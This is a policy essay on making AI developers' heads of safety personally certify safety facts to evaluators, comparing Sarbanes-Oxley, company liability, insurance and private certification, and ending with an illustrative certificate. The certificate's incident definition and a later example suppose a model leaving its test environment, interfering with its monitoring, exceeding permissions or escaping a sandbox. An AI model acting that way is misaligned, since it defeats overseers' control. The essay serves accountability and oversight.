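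Even simple facts may become harder to certify as AI systems do more of the work. Sampath (2026) describes this problem in accounting, where a model may now propose an entry in the company's books and draft its explanation. An officer must still sign for the result, but may have no staff who can explain it. A head of safety would face the same difficulty if an AI system ran the safety tests and summarised the results. ARI proposes that developers disclose how much of their AI systems' research output humans have checked, and an officer could certify the equivalent figure for safety tests.

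### Blame, candour and recruitment

Certification could also push blame onto specialists. Forkner at Boeing, Sullivan at Uber and Brown at SolarWinds all faced charges that were not brought against their chief executives. If a law let each developer choose its signatory, some would probably choose a head of safety who can't delay a release or hire enough staff to check the facts.

A law could require the chief executive to sign too, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does. This would help, but the chief executive would rely on the head of safety's sub-certification and point to it if something went wrong. Richard Scrushy blamed his subordinates at HealthSouth and won an acquittal. An independent chief safety officer of the kind Jayapal proposes might be better protected, because she could tell the board in writing that the chief executive had refused her the staff or time she needed. An officer should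 also be able to sign with exceptions, so that she doesn't have to choose between signing a false certificate and losing her job.

Fear of liability could make companies less candid with evaluators. Much current testing is voluntary, and METR learns a lot from informal conversations with staff. If every answer could become evidence against an officer, lawyers might tell engineers to say nothing beyond the certificate. Cooley (2026) makes a related point about a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The law firm thinks consistent wording is essential because claimants and regulators could later compare this information with a company's other public claims. Consistent wording prevents accidental contradictions, but evaluators may learn more from engineers who speak freely.

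Houston and colleagues' study of earnings forecasts suggests that fear of lawsuits can instead make companies disclose more. But a company can protect itself from claims by warning investors, and an AI developer gains less protection by disclosing risks to a private evaluator.

ARI's blueprint would protect developers that find and correct their own reporting errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. A similar rule for officers would remove one reason to stay silent, but other people could still use the disclosure as evidence. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, for example, a developer's report that its agent could break into computers would help to prove that the developer knew of the danger. Congress could forbid such use, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence. The alternative is to make testing compulsory, so that companies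 can't avoid the risk by refusing to take part.

Capable people might also refuse the job. Those best qualified to run safety at a frontier developer usually have other offers, and the most careful of them may be the least willing to sign a certification. The job could then go to someone who worries less about being wrong.

The seriousness of this problem depends on the standard of fault. Under strict liability, a careful officer could lose her savings because a colleague deceived her, so she would be sensible to turn the job down. A rule that punished only deliberate lies and failures to inquire would give her much less to fear, because she could avoid both. Even then, she might face years of investigation before clearing her name, as Brown of SolarWinds did before the SEC dropped its case. Companies would probably have to pay officers more and guarantee their legal costs, and that guarantee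 would reduce the deterrent.

Copying Sarbanes-Oxley would bring other costs. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that a reassessment of the Act was overdue, especially of section 404(b), which requires outside auditors to report on a company's internal controls. Much of the expense comes from that kind of checking, so a certificate alone would be cheaper, but it would also be less useful because nobody outside the company would have tested what the officer signed.

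### Holding the company liable instead

Martin Petrin, a law professor in Toronto, expects the personal fault of managers to matter less as AI systems become more autonomous. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) explains that the law usually holds a company liable by finding a person who did wrong and attributing that wrong to the company. If an AI system causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw, there may be no such person, so the claim against the company can also fail. He favours asking whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. He notes that some US courts already accept "collective scienter", which combines what different employees knew and treats it as the company's state of mind.

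This approach suits the hypothetical letter's statement that the company has disclosed every incident it knows of. An engineer might know that a model escaped, while the head of safety, unaware of the escape, signs a list that omits it. Neither has lied, but the company can still be liable if the court combines the engineer's knowledge with the signed statement. Several federal appeals courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way in securities cases, so a claimant could not rely on this approach.

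Petrin's argument is weaker when someone lies deliberately. He writes mainly about harm caused by AI systems, and he accepts that most of it still results from identifiable failures in areas such as design, testing and disclosure. An officer who deletes an incident from a list has a guilty mind in the traditional sense. If only the company pays, its shareholders bear the cost of her lie.

Strict liability goes further than Petrin's standard, because claimants would not have to show that the company failed to take care. Under model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would be liable for all catastrophic harm its model caused. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer could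 not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly.

A company that is strictly liable for every catastrophe has less to gain from fooling an evaluator, since a favourable report would not reduce what it owed. But strict liability would not punish a false letter unless a catastrophe followed, so a developer could deceive evaluators for ten years and pay nothing. If a catastrophe did cause $500 billion in damage, the company might go bankrupt after paying a small part of it.

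AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes because developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A certifier hired this way may lose a client if it doubts a safety claim. The article proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would then have a reason to assess the risk before anything goes wrong, because they would lose their own capital if they believed a false claim.

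Insurance would also make some lies easier to prosecute. An officer who hides an incident from METR may not be trying to obtain anyone's money, but one who hides it from an insurer to get a cheaper policy clearly is, and that could be wire fraud. But American insurers can often cancel a policy obtained by deception. Unless the law prevented this, people harmed by a model could lose their compensation because an executive lied.

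Insurers can't cover unlimited losses. Kierans and colleagues suggest following the US nuclear industry, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available. A federal body would certify developers' safety practices, and the cap would encourage developers to take part. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on liability does not limit the damage itself. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can repair the harm afterwards, and that it could not repair an existential catastrophe. It concludes that only licensing, testing before release and a legal power to stop development would work. Personal liability does not depend on that assumption in the same way, because prosecutors can charge an officer over a false certificate before anyone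 is hurt.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) when customers misuse their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to win business.

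The protection Ball proposes would encourage developers to let outsiders evaluate their systems. But it would also make a favourable certificate worth billions of dollars to a large developer, giving its executives a stronger reason to lie to get one. A law based on his idea could withdraw the protection from a company that obtained it by deception. His proposal would leave consumer protection law in force, so the FTC could still act against a company that deceived the public.

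Others reject the exchange. ARI would give developers no immunity for passing an examination. Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 for compulsory testing would also leave companies liable in tort even if they followed all the safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). California's SB 813, which would have offered developers a similar shield, has failed. Under Connecticut's pilot, certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it.

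A law can make both the company and its officers liable, and whether it needs to do both depends on whose interests led to the lie. Suppose a head of safety hides an incident to earn a bonus, exposing her employer to losses far larger than the bonus. The company has good reason to dismiss her and take the bonus back, so making the company liable may be enough. But if the liar is a founder who controls the company, it may be unable to discipline him. The case for personal liability is strongest there, and the penalty has to be one the company can't pay for him.

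### An illustrative certificate

The illustrative certificate below separates claims about facts, controls and opinions, because an officer can be wrong about each in a different way. No regulator or evaluator has adopted it. Financial audits already make part of this distinction. The US agency NTIA notes that they cover both a company's controls and its reported figures, and review management's certified claims about each.

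> ILLUSTRATION ONLY
>
> To: [evaluator]. Model: [name and version]. Date: [date].
>
> Part A: Facts
>
> I have put written questions to the heads of training, security and deployment and read their signed answers. After that inquiry, I believe that:
>
> 1. The model we gave you is the version named above. We intend to release that version, and I know of no planned change that would materially affect your results.
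>
> 2. The attached list includes every incident since [date] that appears in our records or that I or anyone I asked knew about. An "incident" is any occasion on which a model left its test environment, interfered with its monitoring or exceeded its permissions, or tried to do so.
>
> Part B: Controls
>
> 3. I am responsible for the system through which staff report incidents and test results to me. I last examined it on [date]. I attach my findings, including every serious weakness.
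>
> 4. Our staff checked [number]% of the safety test results that AI systems produced or summarised.
>
> 5. I attach every exception or objection that staff raised in answer to my questions.
>
> Part C: Opinions
>
> 6. I believe that our safeguards keep the risk of [specific harm] below the limit in section [number] of our published framework. I attach my reasons, the assumptions that matter most, and the strongest evidence against my view that I know of.
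>
> Part D: Corrections
>
> 7. If I learn before you publish your report that any of these statements was wrong or is no longer true, I will tell you within two working days.
>
> Signed: [head of safety]
>
> I have read this certificate and its attachments. I have not told anyone to leave anything out, and I have given the head of safety the staff and authority to make these inquiries.
>
> Signed: [chief executive]

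In Part A, the officer can state a belief, but she also describes the inquiry behind it. She has an honest defence if the training team lied to her about the model, but if she never asked the questions, her account of the inquiry is false and she knows it. The definition of an incident includes failed escape attempts, so she can't leave them off the list of incidents.

Part B makes no such allowance for belief, since most of it concerns her own work. Item 4 may depend on other people's figures, so a law could allow a defence for reasonable mistakes there. Item 5 protects specialists as well as the evaluator, because an engineer who objects will have a record of the objection.

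A court could hold the officer liable for Part C if she did not believe what she wrote or left out contrary evidence she knew about. Because Part C does not promise that the model is safe, a court could not hold her liable merely because the model later caused harm. An evaluator who disagreed with her could see which assumption led to the disagreement.

Suppose an engineer writes to the head of security, "I think the model got out of the sandbox on Tuesday." If the head of security leaves the report out of his signed answer, he has deceived the head of safety, and her certificate contains a false statement that she honestly believed. If he includes it and she removes it from the list, items 2 and 5 are lies. If the engineer tells nobody, the list may omit the escape without making the certificate false, and only an evaluator with access to the raw logs is likely to find it.

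A legislature could penalize executives personally for knowing or reckless falsehoods in a safety certificate, and fine the company for careless ones. Without a new statute, an executive who lied in the certificate would face only the general laws on fraud and false statements. But an evaluator could already require the certificate as a condition of its work, and say in its report if the developer refused to sign.
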